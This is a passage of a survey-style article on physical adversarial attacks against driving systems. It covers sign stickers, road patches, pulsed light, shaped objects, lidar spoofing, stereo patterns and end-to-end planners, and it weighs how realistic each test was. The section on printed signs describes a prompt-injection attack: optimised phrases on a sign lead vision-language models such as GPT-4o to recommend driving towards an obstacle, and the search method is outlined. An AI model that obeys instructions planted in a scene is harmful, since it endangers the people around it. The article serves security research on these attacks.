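SysAdv worked better at higher speed. At 35 miles an hour, hard braking has to begin 20 metres from the line, and the redesigned FTE hid the sign from YOLO v5 in at least 93 per cent of frames between 35 and 20 metres. At 25 miles an hour, braking can begin as late as about 10 metres from the line, and the detector still found the sign in 96 per cent of frames between 15 and 10 metres. The attack caused no violations at that speed until the researchers made the pattern smoother, and then only in one run out of ten. In the earlier PASS tests, ShapeShifter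 had worked only at the lowest speed, because a slow car takes more frames in the last few metres, where that pattern was strongest. Reducing speed therefore protects a car against patterns that work from far away, but it may make patterns that work close up more effective.

SysAdv shows that a stop-sign sticker can defeat a tracker if the attacker has full access to the detector and knows roughly how the car brakes. Wang and colleagues did not test the sticker on a real car. They listed the white-box assumption and the use of simulation as limitations, and recommended that others measure the effect on commercial systems.

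### Four commercial cars

Several of the same researchers ran that kind of test with borrowed and rented cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 that display road signs to the driver. To protect the manufacturers, they identified the cars only as C1 to C4 and listed five models they might be: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson. C1 displayed stop signs, C3 and C4 speed limits, and C2 both.

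The researchers used the hiding attacks RP2, SIB and FTE because each had already transferred between academic models outdoors. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed patterns for each attack on each of two models of their own, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. With five pairings of car and sign type, this made 30 combinations. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 miles an hour, on top of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the stop sign before passing it, or the speed limit at the moment of passing, so the test did not measure whether the car would brake.

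Every car displayed every unaltered sign. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. This success rate of 6.67 per cent compares with an average transfer rate of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Both successes hid a stop sign from C2, one using RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and the other using SIB designed on YOLO v5. FTE failed on every car, although it had a reported transfer rate of 89.8 per cent and had fooled a commercial car of an unnamed model. RP2, which succeeded once, had an original transfer rate of only 18.9 per cent.

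The gap between 6.67 and 51.6 per cent is smaller than it looks, because the original papers counted frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past the sign. The 30 combinations are also not 30 separate systems. Only two of the cars displayed stop signs, and two of the six patterns worked on one of them. An attacker who could try several patterns on a car like C2 would have succeeded every time with the right one.

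Three runs are also very few. An attack that works in 63 per cent of drives would still fail three times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. More runs were impractical, because testing 14 signs three times took over two hours per car and the light would have changed. The researchers also estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of American cars sold with sign recognition in 2023. This is the combined share of the five candidate brands, so the estimate holds only if one model represents everything its manufacturer sells.

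### Spatial memorization

Wang and colleagues noticed that C2 kept displaying a stop sign until the car had passed it, which suggested that the car was storing the sign's position. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and drove past its former position 20, 40 or 60 seconds later. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, although a tracker typically drops a lost object within three seconds. The researchers called this spatial memorization, meaning that the car remembers a detected sign until it has passed the sign's position. C1 did not do this in any run.

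For a car with such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed throughout the approach. Divide the approach into m segments, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and let x be the probability that the attack succeeds in any one of them. If the segments are independent, the probability that the car never stores the sign is

x × x × … × x = xᵐ.

An appearing attack has the easier task, because it needs to succeed only once. It fails in one segment with probability 1 − x and in all of them with probability (1 − x)ᵐ, so the car stores the false sign with probability

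1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds in 0.5⁵ or 3.1 per cent of approaches, and appearing in 96.9 per cent. Both attacks would score 50 per cent if counted by segment. The difference of 93.8 percentage points is the largest possible for five segments, and it shrinks to zero as x nears 0 or 1. At equal x, appearing is never harder than hiding, because an attack that succeeds in every segment has also succeeded in at least one.

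The full version of the formula allows the success rate to vary with distance. It also calculates m by dividing the distance at which the detector first finds an unaltered sign by the distance the car covers while storing a sign. Wang and colleagues applied the formula to outdoor measurements of white-box attacks and averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour and storage times of up to one second.

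| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Calculated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 did worst between 10 and 5 metres, where it hid the sign in only 10 per cent of frames. For black-box attacks on six other academic models, the average fell from 39.1 to 12.6 per cent, not far from the 6.67 per cent measured on the cars. Apart from that measurement, these figures are calculated, and nobody drove a car towards a sign carrying RP2's white-box pattern to confirm the 6.6 per cent.

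Accounting for memory reverses the ranking of some attacks. SIB's white-box hiding attack had about three times the per-frame success rate of its appearing attack. When the calculation includes memory, the appearing attack succeeds in 87.6 per cent of approaches and the hiding attack in 45.1 per cent. Elaborate designs for appearing attacks also lose much of their advantage. One design, which combines a small pattern for close views with a larger one for distant views, clearly improved the per-frame success rate but raised the calculated system-level rate only from 98.2 to 100 per cent.

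When an attack makes a car read one sign as another, the outcome depends on whether the car replaces its stored reading with later ones. If it does, the attack has to keep the car misreading a speed limit sign until the car reaches it. If it doesn't, only the first reading matters. The four-car study did not test whether cars replace stored readings.

Appearing attacks still have an advantage only if x is above zero, because a car's memory cannot store a false sign that the detector never reports. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 study of false signs, compared several patterns that people had judged acceptable in a user test. In an end-to-end trial with a stop sign, the vehicle stopped every time for the study's own pattern and never for the older patterns.

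### What memory does not explain

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason the attacks did so poorly on commercial cars, but their own results give that explanation only limited support. C1, which had no such memory, resisted all six stop-sign patterns, while C2, which had it, was the only car that any attack fooled. One would expect the reverse if memory were the main protection.

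The slow speed makes C2's failure more striking. Suppose the car needs a full second to store a sign, and the attack hides the sign in 90 per cent of those seconds. An approach of 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 miles an hour, so the attack would hide the sign throughout in 0.9²², or about 10 per cent, of drives. Three successes in three drives would then happen about once in a thousand tries. The two patterns must therefore have hidden the sign from C2's detector almost continuously. The researchers speculate that C2's manufacturer had tuned the detector to avoid false alarms or was using an older design, but they could not check without access to the software.

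C1's resistance must also have come from something other than long-term memory. Its detector may have differed too much from YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN for the patterns to transfer. The same could be true of C3 and C4, which had memory but faced only speed limit signs. Map data can't have helped any of the cars, because the researchers put up the signs temporarily on a roof.

The 28 failed attacks are weaker evidence of safety at normal speeds than they first appear, because the cars were tested at 5 miles an hour. That was the only safe speed on a roof, but it gave cars with memory many more chances to store the sign than they would have on a street. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers the same 50 metres in just under 4 seconds, and the chance of hiding the sign throughout in the example above rises from 10 to about 66 per cent.

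A car can also display a sign too late to stop for it. The formula counts a hiding attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at 6 metres, because the car can still display it. But a car travelling at 30 miles an hour needs 15 metres to stop, so it would still run the sign. Most of RP2's low score comes from such late detections. If the car has one chance to store the sign in each 5-metre stretch, multiplying RP2's rates over the last 30 metres gives a success rate of 0.65 per cent, while multiplying only those beyond 15 metres gives 65 per cent. The attack contributes little to the 65 per cent, since YOLO v2 misses an ordinary sign about as often at that range. Still, the 6.6 per cent applies only to displaying the sign and should not be read as the chance of a missed stop.

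### Misses that come in clusters

The memory formula, like the 2023 simulation, treats misses as independent. On a real approach, the sun, the viewing angle and dirt on the windscreen change little from one frame to the next, so misses tend to occur in consecutive frames.

Dependence between segments can change the formulas' results substantially. With x = 0.5 and five independent segments, a hiding attack succeeds in 3.1 per cent of approaches and an appearing attack in 96.9 per cent. If the conditions on a given day make the attack work in all five segments or in none, both succeed in 50 per cent. Real approaches presumably lie between these extremes. RP2's calculated result is less sensitive to dependence, because an attack cannot succeed at every distance more often than it succeeds at its weakest distance, which is about 10 per cent for RP2.

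Clustering also weakens the reassuring example at 30 miles an hour. A detection rate of 90.4 per cent could mean that the car misses the sign in about one frame in ten on every approach, which is harmless. It could also mean that glare hides the sign for the whole stretch on about one approach in ten, and the car may then run the sign. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to report the longest run of missed frames in each drive, or replay complete recordings through the tracker.

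### Later tests

System-level tests have become more common. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the zero-violation result of 2023 as a main reason for testing attacks on physical vehicles whose software controls the driving. Later simulations gave different results. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used the simulator CARLA to test five published patterns, including ones by Chen, Eykholt and Lu. All five lowered the detection rate, which was 75 per cent for an unaltered sign, and the car braked too late and passed the sign. The 2023 tests had also produced some violations when the car braked gently. A sticker that only delays detection can cause a missed stop when the car has no braking distance to spare.

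*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test, which used a SysAdv pattern in a simulation combining CARLA with the driving system OpenCDA. The simulated car started to brake once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short time, at least two of them consecutive. Without an attack, it stopped before the line at every speed from 20 to 40 kilometres an hour. With the pattern on the sign, its performance fell quickly as speed increased. At 40 kilometres an hour (25 miles an hour), it missed more than half its stops, even when the pattern's brightness was partly adjusted to match its surroundings. With the brightness fully matched, it still missed over 10 per cent. The paper's defence, also called AdROD, uses several varying detectors and prevented nearly all of these failures.

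The outdoor results from the same study suggest the opposite. Wu and colleagues attached a printed pattern to a real stop sign on a private road and drove towards it from 20 metres away.

| Distance from the sign | Share of frames in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 20 to 12 m | None |
| 12 to 8 m | 78% |
| 8 to 4 m | 100% |
| 4 to 1 m | 46% |

The pattern failed beyond 12 metres because the camera could not resolve it well enough. The misses were strongly clustered, but they came late in the approach. In one recorded approach, the detector followed the sign steadily up to frame 125 and began to lose it at frame 126. At 40 kilometres an hour and 20 frames a second, as in the simulation, the camera takes about 14 frames while the car goes from 20 to 12 metres from the sign, and detecting the sign in three of them is enough to make the car brake. From that speed, the car needs about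 10 metres to stop if it brakes hard. So the printed pattern, which hid the sign completely between 8 and 4 metres, would probably not have made this car run the sign.

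## Attacks through road markings, light, lidar and written text

Stickers on stop signs fail mostly because the sign is still small and blurred in the camera frame when the car has to decide whether to brake. In other attacks, researchers have misled driving software through the road surface, the light entering the camera, the lidar, and words on a poster. Some of these attacks use larger or closer targets, and others affect parts of the system that a tracker does not protect. Most of the evidence for them comes from recordings, simulators, miniature roads and parked cars.

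### A dirty patch on the road

In lane centering, a form of level 2 driver assistance, a neural network finds the lane lines in the front camera's image. A controller then plots a path midway between them and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. The car turns its wheels towards that angle by a limited amount at a time. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) attacks the network with a patch that looks like a dirty road repair. The patch contains only shades of grey darker than lane paint and leaves the real lines visible, so a driver still sees a straight lane. The network detects lines that curve to one side.

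The target was OpenPilot, which limits how fast the steering can change. One misread frame can change the steering angle by at most 1.25 degrees, which at 45 miles an hour moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives. The patch therefore has to mislead the network for many consecutive frames. The error then grows quickly, because each frame adds to the steering angle and the car's changing heading carries it further out of its lane.

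Once the car starts to drift, its camera sees the patch from a different position, so frames from a normal drive no longer match what the network will receive. Sato and colleagues solved this with a simple model of the car's motion, which predicts where a wrong steering command will take the car. Their program redraws the next frames from that position and adjusts the patch to work throughout the sequence. It maximises the bend in the detected lane lines, which the controller follows, because parts of the controller are not differentiable and gradients can't be traced from the final steering angle back to the pixels.

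An attack counted as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard on the road. In 80 scenes from recordings of real drives, with the patch added digitally, the attack succeeded at least 97.5 per cent of the time. The car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average, so an attentive driver would usually have reacted too late. In a survey, fewer than 15 per cent of participants said they would take over if they saw the patch 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane.

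Tencent's Keen Security Lab had used a simpler method in 2019. Sato and colleagues write that white stickers on a road without lane lines made Tesla's Autopilot follow a lane that did not exist. They tested whether this kind of attack also works on roads with lane lines by drawing solid white lines in the area of their patch and trying every position. They also tested a patch optimized for many views of a single frame, without accounting for the car's drift. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

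| Length of altered road | Patch designed with the motion model | Patch designed on a single frame | Drawn white lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.8% | 13.8% |
| 24 m | 90.8% | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.8% |

Tencent's stickers covered less than 5 metres. False lines that short are therefore mainly dangerous where the real lines are missing or worn away, at least for a system like OpenPilot.

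Sato and colleagues had no private track for a full-size patch, so they tested parts of the physical attack separately. They printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and filmed them with the camera device that runs OpenPilot. Without the patch, the software computed a steering angle of 0.9 degrees to the right. With it, the angle was 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had designed for. The effect persisted in 12 lighting conditions, from dusk to an overcast noon. They also tested the attack in a driving simulator, from 18 starting positions in each of two scenes, and the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

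The last test used a 2019 Toyota Camry running OpenPilot at 28 miles an hour, with false lane data from the simulator fed directly into its software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. Its collision warning sounded in five of the ten crashes, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency brake never activated.

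These tests cover each step from the printed patch to the collision, but the setups differed between steps. The miniature test used a stationary camera and a patch representing one 12 metres long. The patch in the simulator was 70 metres long, and the Camry test used no patch. The emergency brake's failure is also less alarming than it sounds, because Toyota's system intervenes only when a collision is extremely likely, and cardboard boxes at the edge of the car's path may not have met that condition.

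The attacker needs a copy of the lane-detection model. OpenPilot is open source, and Tencent had shown that outsiders can reverse engineer Autopilot. The patches transferred between three versions of OpenPilot's model 63 per cent of the time on average, but Sato and colleagues did not test them on another manufacturer's system. They say two people could lay the patch in about a minute, and suggest that the pair could pose as road workers. This takes more effort than knocking over a sign, but drivers have no reason to report what looks like a dirty road repair.

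### Projected and pulsed light

Light leaves no trace once the attacker switches it off, and one way to use it is to project an image. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks and defences, describes an experiment in which a vehicle treated false traffic signs projected in view of its cameras as real. This is an appearing attack, so a car that memorizes signs might need to see the false sign only briefly. Lidar is little help, because the sign is projected onto a real surface and the car relies on its cameras to read signs. A projected pedestrian should be easier to expose, because lidar would detect only flat road at that spot.

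Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, used flashing light to corrupt the camera image itself. Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging to capture scenes that are both very bright and very dark. They take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and long ones preserve it in shadow. The merging step assumes that the light stays the same across the exposures. A rapidly flashing lamp breaks this assumption because its pulses fall into some exposures more than others.

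The error is easy to calculate in a simple version of the merging step. Let E be the true brightness at one point of the scene and Δtⱼ the length of exposure j. The camera records Iⱼ = Δtⱼ·E, divides by Δtⱼ to recover the brightness, and takes an average of the results with weights wⱼ. If a pulse adds a brightness F during exposure k only, the average becomes

E + F·wₖ / Σwⱼ.

If a camera averages three equally weighted exposures of a scene with a true brightness of 10, and a pulse adds 60 to one of them, it calculates a brightness of 30. It then compresses the picture to fit a normal brightness range as if the scene were three times as bright, and darker objects can disappear. A strong pulse may instead saturate the exposure, so the software discards it. Long exposures are the most likely to catch a pulse. They also hold most of the detail in dark areas, so those areas may come out black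 if the long exposures are discarded.

Domeke and colleagues tested eight cameras and compared the flashing lamp with a steady light and with flashes at random frequencies. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80 per cent darker than under steady light, and a quarter were at least 80 per cent darker than under random flashes. On a Wyze home security camera, about a third of frames were at least 80 per cent darker in both comparisons. The Wyze camera also switched on its night lighting in all ten trials with the flashing lamp and in none of the 20 trials with the other two lights. Several other cameras produced brighter pictures. Merging exposures does not explain the whole effect, because a camera without HDR also darkened by at least half in 27 to 30 per cent of frames.

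In a limited test on a car, Domeke and colleagues parked a vehicle running OpenPilot and put the lamp 3 metres directly in front of its camera. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 of 100 frames. The areas around a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare nearby. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object stood in the way, but under the flashing lamp it displayed neither. The researchers could not observe the software's internal state, and they do not claim that detection, planning or control had failed. The missing path could mean that the system would have driven on or would have asked the driver to take over.

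An attacker needs only a strong lamp and a clear line of sight, with no knowledge of the camera or the driving software, but the attack is limited to dark places and short distances. On the iPhone, the change in brightness fell by four-fifths between 2 and 8 metres. It also nearly vanished when the surroundings were lit to 239 lux, about a fifth of the level that Sato and colleagues associate with an overcast noon. Someone within 8 metres of a driverless taxi could stop it more reliably by stepping in front of it. The attacker also has little time, because a car at 30 miles an hour covers 8 metres in 0.6 seconds.

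The study also tested a remedy in which the camera compares the exposures before merging them and leaves out any that doesn't match the others. In simulated night scenes, this reduced the typical brightness error from 60 to 13 per cent. The simulation corrupted only the longest of three exposures, so the check might still fail against a lamp that affects two of them.

### One object that both camera and lidar miss

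Carmakers that combine cameras with lidar assume that at least one of the two will be right, and under most attacks one is. A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly its shape, so lidar still detects it, and a laser aimed at the lidar does not hide anything from the camera. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for a single change that affects both sensors, and chose to alter the object's shape. Dents and bulges move the points that lidar measures and alter the shading and outline in the camera image.

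The attack starts with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, whose surface consists of many small triangles. A program moves the corners of these triangles by up to 2 centimetres in each direction, renders the object as the camera and the lidar would record it, and repeats this until neither the camera network nor the lidar network detects it. The lidar networks that Cao and colleagues attacked divide space into cells and use a summary of each cell, such as the average height of its points, instead of the individual points. A point is either in a cell or outside it, so a small movement usually changes nothing and occasionally changes the summary abruptly. This makes it hard to calculate which way to move each corner, so the researchers replaced the yes-or-no test with a smooth approximation that made the calculation possible.

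They attacked the networks in Baidu's Apollo and in Autoware.AI, which at the time detected objects separately in each sensor's data, then combined the results by fixed rules. An attack counted as a success only if the networks for both sensors missed the object, so no rule for combining the results could have recovered it. In 100 recorded street scenes, with the object added digitally, the cone and a bench succeeded every time, and a child's toy car succeeded in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8 per cent of cases. The cone also remained hidden in over 95 per cent of tests at distances from 5 to 35 metres, so it met the requirement that most stop-sign stickers failed.

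The physical evidence is thinner. Early in the project, Cao and colleagues drove a car with a lidar around a 3D-printed cube 75 centimetres wide. The lidar network detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box of the same size. The team lost access to the car before they could test the camera, so they tested both sensors on a model road with a cone at about one-seventh scale. Both networks missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected an ordinary cone at 19 of them. At full scale, these positions would be only 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors. Cao and colleagues give a braking distance of 7 metres at 25 miles an hour, so the model road did not test distances at which a car at that speed could still stop in time.

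The collisions took place in a simulator. A car controlled by Apollo approached the cone at 30 kilometres an hour. Using both sensors, it failed to detect the cone in any frame and hit it in all 100 runs. It stopped for an ordinary cone every time. For reasons of cost and safety, no real car drove towards a full-size cone with both sensors running.

This attack has no simple substitute comparable to Gilmer's fallen sign, because a car with working lidar stops for an ordinary obstacle. An attacker who wants a collision therefore gains something from an object shaped to avoid detection, though one who only wants to damage a car could leave debris on the road. But the attacker needs full access to both the camera and lidar networks, and printing a metre-high cone in one piece takes an industrial printer. Shapes designed for one pair of networks worked on another about 75 per cent of the time,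 but the four pairs shared several components. The tests did not cover networks that merge camera and lidar data at an earlier stage, or cars that add radar.

### False distances

An attacker can also send false signals to the lidar. A second laser, fired at the right moments, can imitate the returning pulses, adding false points or overwriting real ones. The main difficulty is aiming, because the sensor is small and the car is moving. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built equipment that detects and tracks a passing car and keeps the laser pointed at its lidar. They also designed a method that removes objects from the lidar's data and works against newer units, which mark their pulses to recognize the returns.

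The researchers aimed to attack cars at high speed and from far away, but they tested removal on a vehicle that ran Autoware.AI and travelled at 5 kilometres an hour. To avoid damage and injury, they worked at night on a private road, with a licensed driver in the vehicle. The test shows that spoofed data can reach working driving software. However, a car at walking pace can stop within centimetres, so the test is weak evidence of whether the attack would last through a normal approach.

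Other ways of attacking lidar have similar limits. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) uses electromagnetic interference instead of a laser, which makes aiming easier. It hid objects from a car moving at less than 10 kilometres an hour with a reported success rate above 80 per cent, but only from within 4 metres. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) targets the software that works out the car's position by comparing lidar scans with a map. In tests on ground vehicles, it shifted the calculated position by more than 4.2 metres, more than a typical lane width, for all three positioning methods tested. Cars that navigate by such a map depend less on painted lines, so a dirty patch on the road might not fool them, but a false position could still take them out of their lane.

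Some vehicles and robots measure distance without lidar, using two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears further to the left in the right-hand picture than in the left-hand one, and the size of this shift gives its distance. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and d the shift in pixels, the distance is

Z = fB/d.

The software finds d by comparing small areas of the two pictures and choosing the shift with the lowest mismatch C(x, d). *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why stripes disrupt this. If the pattern repeats every s pixels, then C(x, d) is about the same as C(x, d + s), C(x, d + 2s) and so on, so several distances fit about equally well. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 30 centimetres between the cameras, a car 15 metres ahead produces a shift of 20 pixels. If stripes on its back repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 15 and 25 pixels also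 match, which would put the car at 20 or 12 metres.

The University of Florida release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi exploited this weakness by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of it to be closer than it was, an error large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and Rampazzi notes that fences and other regular structures can cause it without any attacker. The release gives no success rates, speeds or distances, so it is hard to compare the test with the others.

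It also gives the impression that a small, simple pattern is enough, but in *DepthVanish* (2025), plain repetition inside a small patch barely worked, and the software put an object 7 metres away at 7.1 metres. The patch needed a more elaborate structure. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) instead covered the target object with a designed texture, so that the software merged the object with its background. In a complete perception system, this led to missed obstacles and faulty paths. Hiding an obstacle in this way could directly cause a collision, whereas the Florida pattern made a vehicle seem too close, and the danger Rampazzi describes is that the traffic behind may not expect a sudden stop.

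### A printed sign as a command

A vision-language model takes pictures and written questions as input and answers in text. Researchers hope the general knowledge in such models will help cars in unusual situations. DriveLM, a research system, gives the model pictures from six cameras, asks it a series of questions about the scene, and then asks what the car should do. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) exploited the model's ability to read by placing signs in the scene with short instructions, such as to proceed or turn left. The model often followed them.

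The model correctly perceives and reads a physical sign, but it wrongly treats the words as an order from someone entitled to give one. In one test, GPT-4o wrote that the vehicle could collide with something if it moved forward, then recommended moving forward because the sign implied that it was safe.

The attack searches for good wording and good colours. Let Iᵢ be one of n pictures, g(Iᵢ, π) the same picture with a sign whose text and colours are π, p the question and f the model. The attacker looks for the π that solves

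maximise Σ 1( f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ\* ),

where yᵢ\* is the answer the attacker wants and 1(…) equals 1 when the model gives it. Another language model proposes short phrases and revises them according to how the target responds. A second search then samples combinations of phrase and colour, keeps the most successful ones, and samples again from similar combinations. Since one sign has to work in many pictures, the attacker need not know exactly what the camera will see. The method is black-box, but Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the instructions the carmaker has given to the model.

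The widely quoted 81.8 per cent success rate on DriveLM comes from a test in which the researchers digitally added the sign to street photographs from a public collection. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer just as often on photographs that the search had not used. The only physical evidence comes from tests with a small robotic car. A second robot stood in its path, so the model's correct output was to stop, and the researchers put a printed sign on or beside that robot. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer.

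| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New street photographs, digital sign | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| New street photographs, digital sign | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, printed sign beside the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
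| Robot car, printed sign beside the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL, a smaller model with public weights, gave the attacker's answer for a third of the street photographs even without the sign, and adding the sign raised that share by only 18 percentage points. According to Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads text better. If that is right, a more capable model could be easier to attack in this way unless its developers train it not to rely on such text.

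The robot results measure the model's answers to photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. In the comparison without an attack, the researchers also removed the objects that carried the signs, so they did not test a blank or irrelevant sign. The model's answers continuously steered a vehicle in only one test, which used a simulated drone that landed on the wrong roof in 92 per cent of runs. None of the tests used a full-size car. The models were general-purpose, without special training for driving, and a carmaker would probably add rules that prevent the car from moving towards a detected obstacle.

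This attack comes closest to Gilmer's idea of a simple method. When the attacker wanted DriveLM to proceed, phrases from the search in black and white succeeded with GPT-4o in 66 per cent of cases, and choosing the colours as well raised this to 84 per cent. Anyone can print a phrase in black and white, but finding a car that would be affected by it is difficult, since the study identifies no driverless taxi whose driving decisions depend on such a model. Passers-by can also read the sign, although some would not understand the Chinese, Spanish and mixed Spanish-English versions, which worked too.

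Ignoring all text would remove the weakness, but cars need to read some of it, such as the signs road workers hold up to direct traffic. Driverless cars already have trouble with these signs. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the software has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. By that standard, it should reject a command to drive into a crossing full of pedestrians, no matter who wrote it.

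### When one network maps images to a path

A pure end-to-end network has no separate detector, tracker or memory of signs, which removes some obstacles for an attacker. In a modular car, a sticker that lowers the detector's confidence from 90 to 60 per cent has no effect if the threshold is 50. An end-to-end network may have no such threshold, so a sticker that only partly disrupts its internal signals could still shift the car's path a little. It also has no explicit rule for remembering a sign after a few detections, although it may learn to do something similar if it receives several frames at once.

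When one network produces the path, an attacker with full access can also search for an attack more directly, by calculating how each pixel affects that path. Sato and colleagues had to bend the detected lane lines because they couldn't trace the steering angle back through the controller. But the attacker also has less to aim at. No single box represents the stop sign, and the network may have learned to slow down for the stop line, the shape of the junction or the cars ahead, so a sticker that defeats a sign detector might achieve little. Researchers have to measure the effect on the path or the drive, because component-level success has no obvious meaning for such a network.

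*Off the Rails* (2026) attacked planners that generate several possible paths and score them with another part of the network. The attack interferes with the scoring so that the planner can choose an unsafe path. The most realistic version uses a single patch that has to work across many recorded driving scenes. With the patch, the share of scenes in which the planner DiffusionDrive came dangerously close to a collision, measured by the time left before impact, rose from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent. Because the scenes were recorded, the test left out the effects of the car's own steering. In a real car, the first wrong turn of the wheel would change every later frame, which might strengthen the attack or carry the car out of its reach.

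*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) did let errors build up, by testing two end-to-end driving systems in the simulator CARLA. The attacks blurred the camera images, as sound waves can by shaking a camera, distorted them as electromagnetic interference would, or digitally added ghost objects. None required knowledge of the network's internals. In the worst case, the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for violations, fell by 99 per cent, meaning the system could hardly drive at all. Sound and interference can reach a camera from outside, but an attacker would need access to the car's electronics to add the ghost objects, so that is not a physical attack on the scene.

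The two studies show that a driving system without a sign detector can still be attacked. Neither compares an end-to-end system with a modular one under the same attack, so they do not show which design is safer.

### How realistic the tests were

The table lists the most realistic test of each attack route and the step still missing between that test and an attack on a car in traffic.

| Route | Study | Most realistic test | What the attacker needs | Missing step |
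|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road surface | Sato and colleagues | Real car at 28 mph, with false lane data fed into its software; printed patch in miniature only | Full access to the lane-detection model; about a minute on the road | A car driving over a full-size patch |
| Pulsed light | Domeke and colleagues | Parked car with a lamp 3 m from its camera | A strong lamp, darkness and a clear line of sight | A moving car, and evidence of a wrong driving decision |
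| Object shape | Cao and colleagues | Full-size object with lidar only; both sensors in miniature; collisions in a simulator | Full access to both networks; a large 3D printer | A full-size object in front of a car with both sensors |
| Lidar spoofing | Sato, Suzuki and colleagues | Removal of objects from the lidar data of a vehicle running driving software at 5 km/h | A laser, tracking equipment and expert knowledge | The same test at normal speed |
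| Patterns that mislead stereo cameras | University of Florida | Pattern projected onto a real vehicle at a test site | A repeating pattern in the right place | Success rates at known speeds and distances |
| Written text | Burbano and colleagues | Photographs of printed signs, taken by a small robot car | A printer, answers from the model and knowledge of its instructions | A full-size car that takes driving decisions from such a model |
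| End-to-end driving | *Off the Rails*; Sahu and colleagues | Recorded street scenes; complete drives in a simulator | A patch in the scene; sound, interference or access to the images | Any test on a real car |

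## Signs blown over, covered or missing, and other natural failures

Hardly anyone has tried the attacks described so far on a car in ordinary traffic. But natural failures do happen there, and US regulators and companies have documented some of them.

Their documents mix two kinds of error. In a perception error, the software misreads the scene or misses part of it, such as another car. In a planning error, the software reads the scene correctly but the car still does the wrong thing. These errors need different fixes, since a better camera won't help a car that detects a flooded lane and drives into it. A fallen stop sign fits neither category well, because the detector is right to report nothing.

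### Signs that have fallen or turned

Wind, a collision or a thief can remove a sign, and the camera image looks the same in each case. Among the signs that Wyoming planned to replace, wear was more common than removal. Unlike a missing sign, a faded stop sign still gives the detector an octagon on a post to recognize.

Tracking cannot recover a sign that is down all day, because the car has no detections from earlier in its approach to carry forward. Spatial memorization fails for the same reason, so only the map can still supply the sign.

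A loose bolt can also let a sign turn on its post. If the sign turns by an angle θ, it appears cos θ times as wide, so at 60 degrees it looks half its normal width. At 90 degrees, the camera sees only the edge of the plate, and the sign may face the cross street, where drivers have priority and the sign does not apply.

A driverless car has stopped for a displaced stop sign at least once. Waymo describes the crash that followed in *Report 30270-6661* (2023) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which requires companies to report certain crashes of automated cars. Somebody had leaned a stop sign against a barrier near the corner of an intersection in San Francisco, where it was visible from the road. In October 2023, a Waymo stopped for the sign, and a pickup truck hit the Waymo from behind. Nobody reported an injury.

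The detector correctly identified a stop sign, but whether the car was right to stop depends on where the sign came from, which Waymo does not mention. If the sign had fallen from that corner, the car handled a damaged sign well. If a road crew had left it there, the driver behind had no reason to expect the car to stop.

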